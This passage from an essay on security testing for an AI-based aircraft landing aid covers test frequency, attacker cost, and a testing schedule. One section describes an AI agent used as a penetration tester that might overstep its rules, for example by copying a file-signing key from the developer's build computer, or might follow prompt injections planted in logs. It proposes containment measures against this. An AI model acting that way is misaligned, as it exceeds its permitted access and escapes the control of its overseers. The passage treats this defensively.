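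The least realistic assumption is that repeated tests are independent. If each yearly test has a separate 50% chance of finding a flaw, only one flaw in eight survives three tests. But if the team runs the same search every year, and that search can find only half of all flaws, the other half will remain after three years or ten. Repeating a weak test can therefore give an airline years of reassuring reports without much new evidence. The team should add a different method or bring in different testers before it spends money on more frequent tests.

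### Faster attackers and slow repairs

AI systems that can write and run code are another reason to repeat tests more often. They could help an attacker analyse a second-hand avionics unit, adapt a published attack or generate thousands of altered files. It is uncertain how much this helps against avionics, because the attacker still needs equipment, a suitable location and some knowledge of aircraft. But a threat model that was realistic at approval may soon underestimate what attackers can do.

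The budget in the threat model shows why. If an attack costs €40,000 today and the cost halves every year, it will cost €5,000 in three years. Many more people could then afford an attack that only a skilled group could afford at approval. The halving time is illustrative, and the developer should replace it with current evidence at each review of the threat model.

Testing is partly a race to find each flaw before an attacker does. As a rough model, let D be the mean time until the developer finds and repairs a flaw, and A the mean time until an attacker can exploit it. If the two events are independent and the chance of each stays constant from month to month, the probability that an attacker can exploit the flaw before the developer repairs it is D/(D + A).

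With yearly tests that each have a 50% chance of finding the flaw, D is 30 months. If A is also 30 months, the attacker wins half the time. If AI tools cut A to 15 months, the attacker's chance rises to 67%, and quarterly tests bring it back to 52%. If A falls to 7.5 months, the attacker has a 62% chance even if every flaw is found on the day it appears, because the repair takes a year.

More frequent tests therefore need a faster way to protect aircraft during the permanent repair. The landing aid already has one for some flaws, because airlines load a new runway database every 28 days. The developer could remove a runway where an attack works, and the aid would stop giving guidance there after an average wait of about two weeks. With quarterly tests, that would cut the mean exposure to about 5 months and the attacker's chance in the last example to 40%. Testers would first have to check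 that the aid does not choose a parallel runway instead. If the flaw affected every runway, airlines would have to switch the aid off, which is easier for an advisory system than for one that flies the aircraft.

Repair costs are the main argument against fixing every flaw immediately. Hickey estimates that each change costs a million dollars, so four separate releases a year would cost at least four million. Each release could also introduce new flaws, and the developer would have to test it from the beginning. It makes more sense to test often, restrict the aid when a finding is serious, and group minor repairs into one release.

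Frequent testing produces more records that an attacker could steal, and it takes engineers' time away from repairing known flaws. The risk from the tests themselves is a weaker argument against testing often, since units tested on a bench never fly.

### Tests run by AI agents

The same technology can make testing cheaper. An AI agent is a language model that can run programs, read the results and choose its next step. It could alter database files overnight, using each rejection by the loader to guide the next attempt. It could also read a defence's code and write an attack to suit it. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but agents may have weakened that conclusion. Testers can check this by planting weaknesses and counting how many the agent finds.

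An agent needs stronger containment than a fuzzer because it can change its plan. Suppose its task is to make the landing aid accept an altered network file. The easiest way might be to connect from the test bench to the developer's build computer and copy the file-signing key. A human tester would know that the rules of engagement exclude that computer. An agent may ignore or misinterpret the same rules even if they are in its instructions, so the bench should be physically unable to connect to that computer.

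The target can also influence the agent through prompt injection. Like any other assistant, the agent may follow instructions planted in a log file or maintenance record that it reads on the bench.

The rules for any bench test still apply, so signals travel through cables and the units never fly. For an agent, containment could also include these measures:

- The bench has its own network, with no route to the internet, the developer's offices or the computers that sign files.
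- The bench units accept only a test key, which units in service reject.

- The agent has no access to real passwords or customer data.
- A separate computer records every command, and the agent cannot edit the record.
- A person can cut the power and the network connection at any time.

Many developers would want to use a language model that runs on another company's computers, which conflicts with the first measure. They could run a smaller model on the bench, or allow one relay that passes messages only to the model's provider. The relay would send design details to another company and give the agent a possible way out, so human testers should try to break out through it before the agent's first run.

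People also have to check the results. An agent may misread a result as a success, or its success may depend on a damaged test unit. An engineer should reproduce each important finding on a fresh production unit before the developer restricts the aid or starts a repair.

### A possible schedule for the landing aid

The schedule below follows from the reasoning above. It is not a rule or an established industry practice, and its deadlines are examples. The first part covers tests triggered by events.

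| Event | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the network | Compare it with the old version, then run the full attack test and the backdoor checks | Before release |
| New camera, loader or other code | Penetration test the changed parts and repeat the most harmful known attacks | Before release |
| Publication of a relevant new attack | Adapt it to the aid and try it on a production unit | 60 days |
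| A service metric passes its threshold | Find the cause and run a stress test in those conditions | 30 days |
| Unexplained false offset or blanking | Save the logs and try to reproduce the event on the bench | Start within 3 days |
| New aircraft type, file-loading method or kind of airport | Review the threat model, trace the connections and test any new route | Before use |
| Break-in at a data or software supplier | Check file hashes, training data and all affected releases | Start within 3 days |

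The second part runs by the calendar, in case an event goes unnoticed.

| Interval | Work |
|---|---|
| Every night | Automated fuzzing and attack searches on the bench, with new random seeds |
| Every 28 days, with the runway database | Review of service data, including the largest errors |
| Every 3 months | Attack search on a production unit, with at least one method that the previous search did not use |
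| Every year | Review of the threat model and accepted risks, then a test by an independent team with new planted weaknesses |
| Every 3 years | Full test by a team that has not tested the aid before, including suppliers, the update process and crews in a simulator |

Quarterly searches can help even if they are fairly weak. Suppose each has a 30% chance of finding a given flaw, and every fourth search is replaced by the yearly independent test, which has an 80% chance. If these chances are independent, the flaw is found after about 5 months on average, compared with 9 months with the yearly test alone. The nightly searches might shorten this further, but the developer should not rely on them until they have found deliberately planted weaknesses.

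These intervals should change with the evidence. If the quarterly search misses most planted weaknesses, the developer should improve it before running it more often. If independent teams using different methods find nothing serious for several years, the developer could reasonably run the full test less often, but should still test in response to events. If attackers start using a new method against similar products, the developer should run the next test sooner.

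The schedule also has to cover old releases. Some airlines may take a year or more to install a new release, and a flaw the developer fixed in release 4.3 remains on every aircraft still running release 4.2. The developer therefore needs to know which release each aircraft carries and to keep testing each release until the last airline has replaced it.
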